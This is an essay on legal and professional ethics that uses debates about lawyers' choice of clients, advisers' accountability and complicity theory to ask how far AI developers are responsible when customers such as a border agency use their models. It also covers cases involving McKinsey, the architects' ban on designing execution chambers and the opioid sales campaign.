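The political philosopher John Rawls offered a way to defend lawyers who refuse to discuss particular clients. In his 1955 paper "Two Concepts of Rules", he distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a single act within it, and argued that the two can need different kinds of reasons.

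He used promising as one example. Suppose Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport on Saturday. That morning a friend invites her to lunch, and Ann works out that lunch would produce slightly more happiness overall, since Ben can take a taxi. If "keep your promises" merely summed up past experience, like "take an umbrella in April", Ann could check whether the advice suited the day and then go to lunch.

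Rawls thought this misunderstood promising. People make promises so that others can rely on them, and Ben cannot rely on Ann's promise if she will reconsider it whenever the expected benefits change. The general good may be an excellent reason to have the practice of promising, but under that practice, someone who has promised gives up the right to decide afresh by asking what would do the most good. The practice can allow exceptions, for emergencies for instance, but Ann may not break her promise just because lunch would be slightly better.

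The same point applies in baseball, where the rules are written down. A batter is out after three strikes. He may believe the game would be better with four, and he can try to persuade the people who write the rules. But if he asks the umpire for a fourth strike for himself, he is either joking or confused. His argument about what makes a good game might be a reason to change the rule for everyone, but it doesn't entitle him to an extra strike under the current rule.

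Wendel applied this to lawyers in 2006. Suppose a lawyer helps the American Nazi Party get a parade permit, as lawyers did in Skokie, Illinois, in the 1970s. A critic may argue that the legal system shouldn't protect such parades. But if the system is good and gives the party this right, on Wendel's view the critic can't condemn the lawyer simply for doing something the system provides for.

Rawls had defended practices by their good consequences. Wendel kept Rawls's two levels but based his case on the purpose of law. People disagree deeply about right and wrong, and law gives them a provisional settlement so that they can live together. He borrowed from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz's example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. If each could ignore the ruling whenever he still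 thought he was right, they would have gained nothing by asking. Wendel thinks that a lawyer who turns away a lawful claim because she finds it immoral is reopening, for that one client, a dispute that the law had settled.

But the baseball comparison fits lawyers imperfectly. The rules fix the number of strikes but let the batter decide whether to swing. If he swings at a terrible pitch, he can't defend himself to his manager by saying the rules allow it. An American lawyer's choice of clients looks more like the decision to swing, since the rules let her accept or refuse a client.

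Wendel's position lets lawyers choose their clients, but only for reasons that belong to the practice of law, much as a manager would judge a batter's choices by whether they were good baseball. A lawyer may turn down a client because she lacks the right skills, or because she has built her career around another kind of work that the profession values, such as civil rights or corporate deals. Wendel accepts that we therefore cannot praise the civil rights lawyer as a hero and condemn the tobacco company's lawyer, because both are doing what the practice allows. Many people will find that hard to believe, since much of what they admire in the lawyers of the civil rights movement is whom those lawyers chose to help.

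### Does Freedman change levels halfway?

Wendel's main complaint is that Freedman defends a lawyer's tactics by pointing to the value of the whole legal system, but lets critics judge her choice of client by ordinary morality. Wendel argues that a theorist has to pick one approach. Either the system's reasons shut out ordinary moral criticism, in which case they protect the choice of client too, or they don't, in which case the lawyer must defend her tactics one by one.

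Freedman can reply with Rawls's own example of promising. Once Ann has promised Ben a lift on Saturday, she can't keep recalculating whether to give it. But her sister can still ask why she made the promise when their mother needed her that day. It would be silly for Ann to answer that promising is a valuable practice, because the practice limits her reasons for breaking a promise but leaves open whether she should have made it. Freedman can treat taking a client the same way. The lawyer is free to choose beforehand and must defend her choice, but once she has taken a client, that person depends on her.

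Both men seem to have practiced law this way themselves. Freedman decided not to defend people accused of rape because he didn't want to discredit a victim who was telling the truth. Tigar said in 1999 that he would probably turn down such a case too, unless a court appointed him. A lawyer who knows she will have to use every lawful means to defend a client has good reason to consult her conscience before she takes the case.

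Wendel thinks a lawyer's reasons for ignoring ordinary morality exist before any client arrives, because they come from her role and her duty to the law. Whether Wendel is right depends on which of Freedman's arguments for zeal one considers. Freedman argues that a vulnerable client should not have to fear that his lawyer will turn on him. That supports loyalty to existing clients but gives a stranger no claim on the lawyer. But Freedman also argues that zealous lawyers protect human dignity against the state, and a despised man who cannot find a lawyer needs that protection at least as much as one who has a lawyer.

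The charge of inconsistency is half right. Freedman is consistent when he defends zeal by what a lawyer owes a client who has entrusted his case to her. But when he defends it by the good that zealous lawyers do for a free society, he needs to explain why the same good doesn't also excuse a lawyer from justifying her decision to take the case.

Another difficulty with Freedman's line is that the public often objects to a lawyer's tactics rather than the choice of client. In 1997 New York police officers tortured a Haitian immigrant, Abner Louima, and left him with severe internal injuries. At the trial, the lawyer for one of the officers suggested that consensual sex might have caused them. That lawyer faced widespread outrage, while the lawyers for the three co-defendants did not. People seem to have accepted that the officers needed lawyers and objected to what one lawyer did. Freedman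 would have us ask that lawyer to justify taking the client, but not to justify the tactic, provided it was lawful.

Sometimes the choice of client already depends on how the lawyer plans to represent him. In 1997 the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore debated whether to represent a Swiss bank over its handling of gold that the Nazis had stolen from Jewish victims. Its partners decided to accept only if the bank meant to act responsibly, and a senior partner, who was also president of the American Jewish Committee, said publicly that the bank had promised to be open and fair. Twelve of the firm's younger lawyers protested that the bank's real interest was in limiting what it paid. The firm's justification was the kind Freedman wanted, with reasons about one client and one task, but it rested on a prediction about the client. The judge who supervised the litigation over Holocaust victims'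 assets later found that the Swiss banks had made frivolous and offensive objections. If a lawyer justifies taking a client by saying that he will behave well, people can fairly ask her to justify it again when he doesn't.

### What happens to the lawyer's conscience?

Gerald Postema and Richard Wasserstrom, philosophers who wrote about legal ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, doubted that any institution could relieve a person of so much moral judgement. Postema warned that a lawyer who spends years setting her own views aside might start to identify with the detachment and end up in what he called "a kind of moral prostitution". Letting her refuse clients on moral grounds looks like an obvious remedy.

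Wendel replies that this argument proves too much. He describes a robber who has admitted his crime to his lawyer. The victim, confused by a blow to the head, testifies that the robbery took place at midnight. It took place at two in the morning, and at midnight the robber was playing poker with three respectable friends. A Michigan bar opinion from 1987 concluded that the lawyer may call the friends to describe the game. Every word they say will be true, but the lawyer will be using it to mislead the jury, which in ordinary life we would call dishonest. Wendel argues that if a lawyer's conscience entitles her to refuse clients, it should also entitle her to refuse to put on this defence.

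That is a good reply to Freedman, who wants to protect the poker defence. It is a much weaker reply to Postema and Wasserstrom, who can answer that lawyers should also think harder about misleading juries.

Wendel also argues that a lawyer who follows the rules of her role still uses her judgement. She judged the practice as a whole when she joined it, and she can see the poker defence as a way of making the state prove its case. But she approved a set of rules years ago, and she may discover what they involve only when she is standing in front of a particular jury.

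Even in 2006, Wendel did not want to forbid all refusals on grounds of conscience, because he thought the profession might then attract only people who didn't mind such a rule. He discusses a Massachusetts lawyer who represented only women in divorce cases because she believed that courts often treated them unfairly. A state agency found that she had unlawfully discriminated against men. Wendel would let lawyers with commitments this deep refuse clients, along with a few others who would otherwise have to give up their principles or their profession, but he would still expect moral refusals to be rare.

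### Who gets a lawyer if lawyers choose?

Stephen Pepper was concerned about clients, because most people cannot use the law without a lawyer's help. If lawyers helped only with projects they approved of, citizens would in practice have only the rights that lawyers liked. Pepper described this as rule by an "oligarchy of lawyers".

Freedman asked lawyers to explain their choice of clients, not to refuse anyone. But if explaining becomes unpleasant enough, lawyers may avoid clients they would have to explain, and then Pepper's worry applies to Freedman's proposal too.

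In 2006 Wendel found little sign that lawyers turning people away on moral grounds was a widespread problem. Lawyers object to different people. One public defender would not build a practice around representing police officers, and a Catholic lawyer might refuse to help a girl seek a court's permission for an abortion. Law students often told Wendel that they would never work for tobacco companies or polluters, but those companies have no trouble hiring the best firms in the country. The Oklahoma City bombing defendants and a Texas leader of the Ku Klux Klan also found good lawyers. Far more people go without a lawyer because they can't afford one than because lawyers object to them.

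The serious failures happened when lawyers shared a prejudice or a fear. In the 1950s and 1960s, almost every white lawyer in the South refused to represent civil rights plaintiffs. During the anti-communist campaigns of the early 1950s, suspected communists struggled to find counsel, and the American Bar Association wanted all lawyers to swear an anti-communist oath. Requiring lawyers to justify their choices publicly would have helped little in either case. A white Mississippi lawyer would have had to explain himself mostly to his neighbours, who would have demanded an explanation only if he took a Black client.

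David Luban, one of Pepper's critics, defends moral choice by comparing a lawyer who refuses to help with a nasty scheme to friends or relatives who refuse. Societies have always discouraged bad behaviour this way, and he sees no reason to exempt lawyers. Wendel answers that nobody has a right to a particular friend, whereas a client is trying to use rights the law has already given him. Luban's comparison is most persuasive when the client can easily go elsewhere, because then the lawyer withholds only her own help.

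William Simon, another legal ethicist, points out that lawyers already ration justice, since most people can't enforce most of their rights. If lawyers must choose, he argues, they should prefer clients whose claims have more legal merit and serve justice better. Wendel objects that lawyers acting in good faith often disagree about what the law requires, so a client may lose a valid claim because his lawyer misjudged it. That is a reason for humility, but lawyers who don't have time for every client must still choose among them.

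Many who would let lawyers choose their clients make an exception for the last lawyer in town, who must take the case if everyone else has refused. This seems sensible, because her refusal would do what Pepper feared. But a lawyer rarely knows that she is the last. In a town with twenty lawyers, each can honestly believe that one of the other nineteen will help, and all twenty may refuse.

Wendel considers the exception reasonable as a professional regulation, but he doesn't think it identifies what is wrong with refusing. In his view, a lawyer who turns down a lawful claim on moral grounds shows disrespect for the law, whether she is the first lawyer the client asks or the last. This view is hard to accept in the case of South African Airways, which the law firm Covington & Burling dropped as a client when South Africa's apartheid government owned it. Wendel assumes that the airline had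 little trouble finding another firm. If so, the airline lost almost nothing, and it is not clear that anyone was wronged. The last-lawyer exception has practical problems, but it at least focuses on the clients whom a refusal would hurt.

### When an explanation hurts the client

Brown rejects Freedman's demand that lawyers justify their choice of client. He argues that answering it could badly damage a defendant's relationship with their lawyer and make a fair trial harder to get. In his view, other lawyers have no right to question the choice, and the lawyer who made it should resist the urge to explain.

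An honest explanation might do harm. Suppose a defence lawyer tells reporters that she took a case because she believes her client is innocent. If she gives no reason for taking her next case, people may infer that she thinks that client is guilty. If she says instead that even guilty people deserve a defence, people may conclude that her current client is guilty. Some of her best reasons may also depend on things he told her in confidence.

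Brown proposes instead that lawyers with no part in the case defend the lawyer who took it. Charles Fried, Ronald Reagan's former solicitor general, did this when he wrote in support of the Guantánamo lawyers after the attacks on them. Brown thinks such lawyers are more credible because they are detached, and that the profession's rules imply that they have a duty to speak up.

They can explain why the system needs defenders, but they usually don't know why this lawyer took this client, which is what Freedman was asking. In effect, Brown argues for publicly answering a different question from Freedman's. That may be the right policy for a defendant whose trial is approaching. It would be a poor reason for General Motors' lawyers to stay silent, because their client wasn't facing a criminal jury and could afford its own publicity.

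The danger to a trial is also temporary. A lawyer could wait until after the verdict to give her reasons, as long as she kept her client's secrets. Until then, she could answer to colleagues in private, which fits the responsibility to his profession that Tigar accepted.

### Regret and shame

By 2022 Wendel had moved considerably towards Freedman's position. He still believed that lawyers are usually right to represent even terrible people, and that the value of law gives them a strong reason to do so. But he no longer thought that this reason was conclusive or that it excluded ordinary moral considerations, and he considered many campaigns to shame lawyers ethically defensible. He wrote that "some justification is called for" when a lawyer takes a client, and that she should welcome the chance to give it.

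He was partly worried about people treating their role as a complete answer to moral criticism. Twentieth-century officials took part in atrocities and said they were doing their jobs. His more recent example is Rod Rosenstein, deputy attorney general under Donald Trump, whom critics blamed for going along with a border policy that separated children from their parents. If Rosenstein's role exempted him from ordinary morality, nobody could criticise him for that.

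Wendel also thinks a person can make the right choice and still have done something wrong. He takes an example from the philosopher Greg Cooper. In Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, Captain Vere must decide whether to execute a sailor who killed a man without meaning to. Even if naval law gives Vere the stronger reason and he is right to follow it, he has cause to feel terrible about the sailor. Philosophers call what is left over after such a choice a "moral remainder", which for a lawyer might be regret, guilt or shame about what she helped a client do.

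Regret may also make a lawyer better at her job. If she is reluctant about a client, she is more likely to notice when he is pushing her past what the law allows, and less likely to become as detached as Postema feared. Wendel thinks that in some cases she may owe the public an explanation or some act of atonement. When lawyers agreed to represent the Swiss banks, Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center said of them, "I guess that's what you have Yom Kippur for", though he conceded that the banks had a right to counsel.

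Unlike Wendel's earlier theory, this one gives lawyers no clear way to decide. It holds that the reasons for serving a client are strong but can be outweighed, and Wendel admits that there is no tidy answer to when that happens. He can reply that the earlier theory only seemed to settle the question. Lawyers do regret representing some clients, even when they were right to do so, and a theory that can't make sense of that regret is incomplete.

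His case for regret is stronger than his case for shaming. A lawyer's private regret doesn't harm her client, but a public campaign can make him lose his lawyer. The legal scholar Deborah Rhode observed that such campaigns have historically hurt powerless clients the most. When King & Spalding gave up the marriage case, the partner in charge, Paul Clement, moved to another firm and continued to represent the House of Representatives, but few suspected communists in the 1950s had a lawyer who would do that for them.

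## Does the lawyer's defence hold where no court stands between the service and the harm?

Freedman, Tigar and Wendel argued mostly about lawyers who go to court, but many lawyers rarely do. They negotiate deals, draft contracts and tell clients what the law allows. In 1978 Murray Schwartz, an American law professor, concluded that these lawyers could not use the courtroom lawyer's moral defence.

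### Schwartz on advocates and advisers

In "The Professionalism and Accountability of Lawyers", Schwartz argued that if an advocate follows her profession's rules, nobody may hold her morally accountable for her methods or for what her client gains by them. He compared this protection to a demurrer, a plea that there is no case to answer even if every alleged fact is true.

His reason was that the legal system requires the lawyer to try to discredit truthful witnesses and make arguments she disagrees with. *The Moral Accountability of Advocates* (Heffernan, 1986) quotes the line that she has to do this "because the system demands that". We can tolerate the demand because the opposing lawyer can expose a misleading argument, and a neutral judge or jury can reject it.

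Schwartz denied this protection to negotiators and advisers, who usually work without an opponent and a judge. Suppose a landlord's lawyer persuades an elderly tenant who has no lawyer to give up a valuable lease for very little money. Once she signs, the deal takes effect without review by a judge. An adviser may meet even less resistance. If she shows a company how to move its money out of reach of people it has injured, those people may not hear about it for years. On Schwartz's view, both lawyers have to answer criticism of their work, though they may have good answers.

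An AI developer is in much the same position as the adviser. It supplies a capability before any dispute arises, and the border agency can detain a traveller without first persuading a judge that the model ranked her correctly.

Heffernan thought Schwartz was too generous even to advocates. Since American lawyers can refuse a client, they can also agree to serve only if the client gives up some objectionable tactic. A lawyer who accepts without conditions can usually foresee what her duty of zeal will require, so she can't later claim that the rules left her no choice. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that signs a contract giving up any say over how a customer uses its model.

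Charles Fried had defended lawyers differently, arguing that when the law creates the opportunity for a wrong and prescribes every step of it, the wrong belongs to the institution. Heffernan replied by imagining people who represent themselves in court, such as a landlord seeking an eviction. The law prescribes the landlord's every step too, but he still chose to evict, and a lawyer who freely takes the case has also made a choice.

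Heffernan accepted that a lawyer who owes a justification may have an excellent one, and that the court can be part of it. If judges and juries reliably stopped unjust claims, he wrote, there would be little need for lawyers to refuse them. Refusal becomes important when the court can't prevent the harm. So a developer could accept that it owes reasons and still argue that some other institution will catch a customer's misuse.

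Gillers (1986), in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person?*, wondered why only lawyers should have this defence. He imagined a manufacturer lawfully selling rubber bullets to South Africa's apartheid government. The manufacturer needs a lawyer to get an export licence and a supplier for the raw materials. If the lawyer may say that she only helps people do what the law allows, it is hard to see why the supplier can't say the same.

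### Luban's chain of justification

The lawyer and the supplier would both make an institutional defence, arguing that an act open to moral criticism is excused because a justified institution assigns it to their role. Luban (2009) opens *The adversary system excuse* with a blunt version, from someone who insists that "the lawyer is a technician" whose job is to protect the client. Luban spent much of his career working out when such a defence succeeds.

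His test has four conditions, as Ellmann (1990) explains in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*. Suppose a defence lawyer harshly cross-examines a truthful witness. She can appeal to her role only if the cross-examination is an instance of zealous defence, her role requires zealous defence, the institution needs that role, and the institution is morally justified. If any condition fails, she has to defend the cross-examination as anyone else would.

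Luban adds that the excuse is only as strong as the case for the institution. He thinks the case for the adversary system in civil disputes is modest. We need some way to settle disputes, this one works about as well as the alternatives, and replacing it would be expensive and confusing. These are good reasons to keep the system, but they would not excuse much harm done in its name.

One of Luban's examples is a wealthy man who owed $5,000 to an old friend and former employee. The man's lawyer got him out of paying by pointing out that the time limit for suing had passed. Luban thinks a time limit is a sensible rule, but he does not think the civil justice system is good enough to excuse a lawyer for helping a rich man cheat his friend.

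Luban gives criminal defence a much stronger excuse, because its purpose is to protect an accused person from the state, even if some guilty people go free. He extends that protection to weak parties facing powerful private institutions, such as someone fighting a large finance company over a refrigerator bought on credit. But he withholds some of it from men accused of rape, because he thinks the woman needs protection too.

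Edmundson (1990), in *Lawyers' Justice*, objects that Luban underrates civil courts. People who might otherwise fight each other accept a court's decision partly because someone argued their case as hard as they would have themselves. Helping to keep the peace this way could give civil lawyers a stronger excuse. The objection is fair, but it is strongest when both sides have a lawyer, and the tenant who signed away her lease had nobody to represent her.

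A developer that supplies a border agency can't easily use the criminal defender's excuse. The defender is excused because she protects a weak person from a powerful state, whereas the developer is helping the state. The developer would have a much better claim to the excuse if it sold the same model to a charity that represents detained travellers.

### What a court supplies

Even a modest civil court protects the person who may lose. Her own lawyer can attack the other side's case, and a neutral person decides. She receives notice of the claim before the decision, and the court keeps a record that the public can usually read. Rules, such as those against forged documents and perjury, limit the means each side may use. She can appeal if the court gets it wrong.

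When the customer is an ordinary business, there may be reasonable substitutes for most of these. Suppose a furniture shop uses a model to decide refund requests and refuses Nadia a refund on a broken sofa. She learns of the refusal at once and can dispute it with a photograph. If the shop won't reconsider, she can ask her card company to reverse the payment or go to a small-claims court, and either can decide against the shop. Consumer law also limits what the shop may do, Nadia has the emails and can post a review, and if everything fails, her loss is limited to the price of the sofa.

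The developer can justify serving the shop without knowing its name. It can say that businesses that handle refunds operate under consumer law, and that their customers notice quickly when something goes wrong and have somewhere to complain. This justification applies to the whole category, so it would cover thousands of shops.

The traveller has far less protection when the agency's model ranks her. Nobody argues on her side while the model processes her file, and she may not get a lawyer quickly afterwards. American immigration regulations, for example, give people seeking entry no right to a lawyer during inspection unless they are the focus of a criminal investigation and have been taken into custody. The officer may also trust the ranking more than a judge would trust a lawyer, because a judge expects each lawyer's argument to be one-sided, while a score looks like a neutral finding.

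The officer who decides works for the agency that bought the tool. She may read the whole file conscientiously, but she isn't neutral in the way a judge is, and she may worry more about releasing someone at the top of the list than about detaining someone wrongly. A judge might review the detention later or never see it. In the United States, officers can order the deportation of some people who arrive without valid papers, with no hearing before a judge.

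The traveller can't challenge the ranking if she isn't told that a model ranked her. The agency may keep a record of every score, which would help an inspector, but the public can't read it.

The law limits the agency's means by restricting whom it may detain and for how long, and the developer's usage policy may forbid the ranking or require human review. But an agency can break the usage policy for months if nobody outside the agency knows what the tool does.

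Even if the traveller can appeal, the fault may remain. Suppose the model mistook the letterhead on a letter from her employer, a hospital, for a forgery. She calls the hospital, proves the letter is real, and a judge releases her. The judge may never learn about the model, which will make the same mistake with the next nurse. By contrast, a trial judge who misreads the law usually gives reasons, and a higher court can correct them for everyone.

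### What else stands between a sale and harm?

Developers can reasonably reply that institutions other than courts can stand between the service and the harm. A legislature decided whom the border agency may detain. Regulators may inspect the agency's systems, and the agency's lawyers should check the ranking tool before anyone uses it. If all of these fail, the traveller can sue.

Warner (2021) describes how Stephen Pepper defended lawyers in similar terms, arguing that developed countries have legislatures, courts and administrative agencies to make their laws, and that the public can hold these bodies to account. A developer could make this argument with even more justification than a lawyer, since its directors may know nothing about border control.

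Under this reply, these safeguards should also be compared with real courts, which miss things. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a Minnesota case that Luban discusses, a lawyer defending against an injury claim learned that the injured man had a life-threatening aneurysm he did not know about, and did not tell him. The adversary and the judge could not correct for a fact they had never heard. A good regulator with a right to see the border agency's files might do better.

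Developers can also say that selling widely helps supply the missing adversary. The traveller's lawyer can use the same model to translate her documents and find the agency's mistake. This real benefit is a reason not to sell only to governments, but it helps only travellers who get a lawyer in time and learn that there was a ranking to challenge.

If the market is also a justified institution, the developer could adapt Luban's chain. Markets let people get what they need without asking anyone's approval, and much of that benefit would disappear if every seller questioned every buyer. So perhaps the market justifies the role of a seller who sells to anyone the law allows, just as the adversary system justifies the role of an advocate.

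This is convincing for the furniture shop, which can test the model, compare its price with those of other models and switch if it performs badly. The shop has good reason to notice a poor product because it bears much of the harm.

The argument fails in two places when the customer is the border agency. First, markets work well largely because buyers and sellers each look after their own interests, and the traveller is neither. The agency might be happy with a tool that detains too many people if it also makes the queue move faster. Second, a company in a market is usually free to refuse a sale, so the developer can't say that its role as seller required it to supply the agency.

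Gillers pointed out that lawyers may say they keep society's promise to let people do whatever is lawful, but they ordinarily turn away clients who can't pay. A developer that turns customers away for commercial reasons would find it just as hard to present each sale as a public duty.

### Secret, fast and irreversible harm

The developer's other safeguards are most useful when someone can discover a harm, stop it and put it right. If Nadia's shop wrongly refuses 200 refunds, a regulator can order it to pay those customers, and the developer can reasonably rely on that.

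Secrecy weakens lawsuits most, because people can't sue over something they don't know about. For the same reason, it makes it harder for newspapers to report on harm and for voters to respond to it. A few legislators may receive a confidential briefing, but they will struggle to check it if they can't consult outside experts. When an agency uses a model on a classified network, its own inspectors and lawyers may be the only people who can object.

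Courts and regulators may also act too late. If officers put the traveller on the evening flight home, her lawyer may not file the right papers until the next morning. A regulator who audits the agency once a year can improve later rankings, but she can't help travellers who have already been sent home. Legislatures can forbid a practice in advance, so speed is mainly a problem when the practice is new. The agency turned its translation tool into a ranking tool with a software upgrade, and legislatures rarely change the law that quickly.

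If the traveller fled her country because its police tortured her, a later court judgment can't undo her return. The prospect of a lawsuit may still make an agency more careful.

Schwartz's worry about advisers applies to the customer's own lawyers, even though they look like the most promising safeguard here because they can see secret plans and stop them in advance. In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department secretly advised the CIA that it could waterboard a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, without breaking the law against torture. No lawyer argued the other side before a judge. The CIA waterboarded him dozens of times that month. The department withdrew its main opinion on the torture law in 2004, after it leaked.

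A company that supplied the CIA could have said that government lawyers had approved the programme, and the lawyers could have said that they were only advising their client. But nobody had the job of weighing both sides. In a trial, a judge or jury does that, so it matters less that each lawyer serves only her client.

A developer that relies on another institution should therefore be able to name it and explain how that institution would learn of the harm in time to act. For refunds, the developer can do this once for the whole category. For the border agency, the developer would need facts about the agency, such as whether an independent inspector can read the scores and whether a traveller can get a hearing before her flight.

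### Architects and the execution chamber

Architects also serve clients without a court to test each commission. In December 2020 the American Institute of Architects, the profession's main US association, changed its ethics code to forbid members from knowingly designing spaces intended for execution or torture, including indefinite or prolonged solitary confinement.

The institute had rejected a similar proposal in 2014. Its president at the time thought that members with strong objections would leave such buildings to their colleagues. Each architect was free to follow her conscience, but a junior architect who objected to designing an execution chamber had to argue with her employer alone. Since 2020 she has been able to say that her profession forbids it. A barrister can similarly cite the cab-rank rule to people who dislike her client, but that rule requires her to take the work.

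The absence of a court doesn't explain the execution ban, because American prisoners on death row have had a trial, a lawyer and usually years of appeals, which is nearly everything on the list. The institute objected that architects should protect people's health, safety and welfare, and that designing a room for killing someone contradicts this. A profession can therefore refuse a use because of what the use is, even if a court has carefully approved it.

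Solitary confinement is different, because prison staff often impose it without a judge. They may isolate a prisoner for breaking a rule and then extend the confinement. The Mandela Rules, the United Nations' standards for the treatment of prisoners, define solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and call it prolonged after 15 consecutive days. The prisoner lacks much the same thing as the traveller.

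The institute bars its members from designing for prolonged isolation, but the words "knowingly" and "intended" mean that applying the rule still takes some judgement about individual buildings. The drawings for an execution chamber show what it is for. A plain cell with a heavy door could hold a prisoner overnight or for ten years, so the architect has to ask the prison how long it plans to hold people there. Outside the rule, the institute leaves the choice to the architect, including whether to design ordinary prisons at all.

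A general-purpose model is more like a prison cell than an execution chamber, because you can't tell from its design how a customer will use it. Even if a developer bans the use of its model for law-enforcement decisions to detain people, as Anthropic does, it still has to find out what a border agency intends to do with the model.

The rule has limited force. The institute can expel members but can't take away their licences, and architects who aren't members can still accept the work, so a prison that wants isolation cells will probably find someone to design them.

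### McKinsey and its clients

Management consultants give advice, so Schwartz's worry applies to them. The consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, for about 15 years until 2019. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction. McKinsey kept working for Purdue, and in 2013 it recommended ways to "turbocharge" sales, such as focusing on doctors who already prescribed a lot of OxyContin.

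Nearly every safeguard that AI developers point to was present in the OxyContin case. Congress had passed laws on addictive drugs, the Food and Drug Administration regulated OxyContin, and Purdue had its own lawyers. Patients could legally get the drug only if a trained doctor prescribed it. People could also sue, and eventually did. In 2021 McKinsey agreed to pay $573 million to settle claims by 47 states and other American governments, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2024 it agreed to pay another $650 million to resolve a federal investigation.

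These safeguards were not enough. The lawsuits succeeded only after many people had died, and the sales campaign was meant to influence the doctors. It is hard to say how many deaths McKinsey's advice contributed to, since Purdue made its own decisions and other companies sold opioids too. But an adviser can't comfortably rely on a doctor's judgement while helping a client to change it. The border agency's tool raises a similar problem, because the officer who is supposed to check the ranking sees it before she decides.

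McKinsey could have defended the work by category fairly easily, because drug companies make useful products and consultants routinely help companies sell more. The problem became obvious only when someone considered the facts of the case together. The client's affiliate had already admitted misleading people about addiction, and the client wanted to sell more of the same addictive drug.

McKinsey stopped advising on opioids in 2019 and, around the same time, tightened its rules for choosing clients. It says it now refuses to serve political parties in any country, or defence, intelligence, justice and police institutions in undemocratic countries. For other work, it considers the country, the institution, the topic, the individuals involved and any operational risks.

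Considering the institution and the topic together would have helped with Purdue, where neither looked alarming alone. It would also separate the border agency's translation tool from its ranking tool, which involve the same institution but different topics. Outsiders can't tell how well McKinsey applies these questions, because it rarely names its clients. The 2024 settlement added some outside pressure, since McKinsey agreed to set up procedures for identifying and reviewing high-risk work, and to stay out of the marketing and sale of controlled drugs for the five years of the agreement.

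McKinsey can do this partly because it sends people to work with each client for weeks or months, so it knows what the client wants. A developer can't learn that much about every furniture shop that rents its model. But a contract to supply a border agency is large enough to involve lawyers, security checks and months of negotiation, during which somebody could ask what the agency will do with the travellers at the top of the list.

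## How far is the maker of a dual-use product responsible for what buyers do?

Unlike a lawyer or consultant, who works on one client's problem, a manufacturer sells the same product to thousands of buyers and never meets most of them. Manufacturers therefore often argue that a buyer who misuses a product bears all the blame. This is usually right for a kitchen knife, but it is less convincing if the maker knew what the buyer was planning or could easily have found out.

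### Two meanings of dual use

In defence and trade policy, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. A satellite receiver, for example, can guide a hiker or a missile. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) uses the term in this sense and calls AI the "quintessential" case.

Researchers who worry about misuse often use "dual use" to mean that people can use a technology for good or for harm, but they disagree about which harms count. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, Van Miltenburg (2025) contrasts a broad definition, which covers unintended consequences that make people's lives worse, with a narrow one, which covers only deliberate misuse. For example, software that writes persuasive messages can help smokers quit, but a fraudster could use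 it to steal pensioners' savings, which meets the narrow definition. If a patient dies because a doctor trusted a faulty machine-written summary, only the broad definition applies, because nobody intended harm.

Van Miltenburg surveyed 23 researchers who work on text-generating software. One called the question ridiculous because matches, hammers and kitchen sinks can do harm too. Van Miltenburg replied that academics hold a privileged position and should think about how their work affects society. That is true, but it doesn't explain why an AI model is different from a hammer. A better answer is that a hammer adds little to what a burglar can already do, and its maker can't stop him after the sale. A developer that rents out a model may add a great deal to what a customer can do, and can stop supplying that customer at any time.

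General-purpose AI fits neither meaning of "dual-use" well. The same model can draft letters for a hospital and for an army, and the army can turn it to military work just by writing different instructions. Some of the most worrying government uses, including the border agency's ranking of travellers, are civilian. The agency is not malicious, either. It wants to catch people with forged papers, and the ranking will sometimes help.

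Security researchers have long dealt with dual-use tools. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote-desktop software, which technicians use to repair computers from a distance and intruders use to stay inside a network. Defenders work out what normal use looks like and watch for anything else. This is much harder with a general-purpose model because it has so many normal uses.

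If a developer says its model is dual-use, we learn that someone could misuse it. To decide whether the developer shares the blame when someone does, we need an account of complicity.

### Kutz on taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz examined harms that many people cause together. Thousands of airmen took part when Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz pointed out that if people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for a harm like this.

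Kutz's solution, which he called the Complicity Principle, is that I am accountable for what others do if I intentionally participate in it, and for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains the idea with Kutz's example of a picnic. You buy the cheese and I buy the wine, each meaning to do our part, so each of us can say we had a picnic. Kutz thinks people who do their part in a wrong are connected to it in the same way.

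It is less clear how this applies to suppliers. Kutz describes two partners who rob a bank with a shotgun. The dealer who sold it should have checked his customer's police record but didn't. When we say that "they" robbed the bank, do we mean the dealer too? His carelessness made the robbery possible, but he wasn't trying to do his part in it.

Kutz is stricter with people who work steadily for an organisation and prefer not to think about its aims. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some go into land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory gets money from the US Defense Department for research that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she would hardly need the disclaimer if she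 didn't already feel implicated.

Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves easily. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her work is coherent given the organisation she works with, regardless of what Miriam believes. This test is useful for companies, because it is even harder to establish what the people running a company believe. A developer that builds a special model for security agencies and trains it to refuse them less often can't coherently describe itself as a neutral seller that happens to have some government customers.

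### Lepora and Goodin on contributing

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that Kutz's test for complicity is too strict. If you give a Boy Scout money for his troop's project, you have contributed to the project without joining the troop. Similarly, they think you are complicit in someone else's wrong if you voluntarily contribute to it and you know, or should know, that you are contributing and that it is wrong. You don't have to join in or want the wrong to happen.

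Other philosophers have moved in the same direction. Lawson's *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013) widens Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for blame. Katz finds it hard to see buying from a company that does wrong as joining a group action, but argues that the purchase can still contribute to the harm. Similarly, in most sales by AI developers, the seller doesn't join the customer's project but can still contribute to harm.

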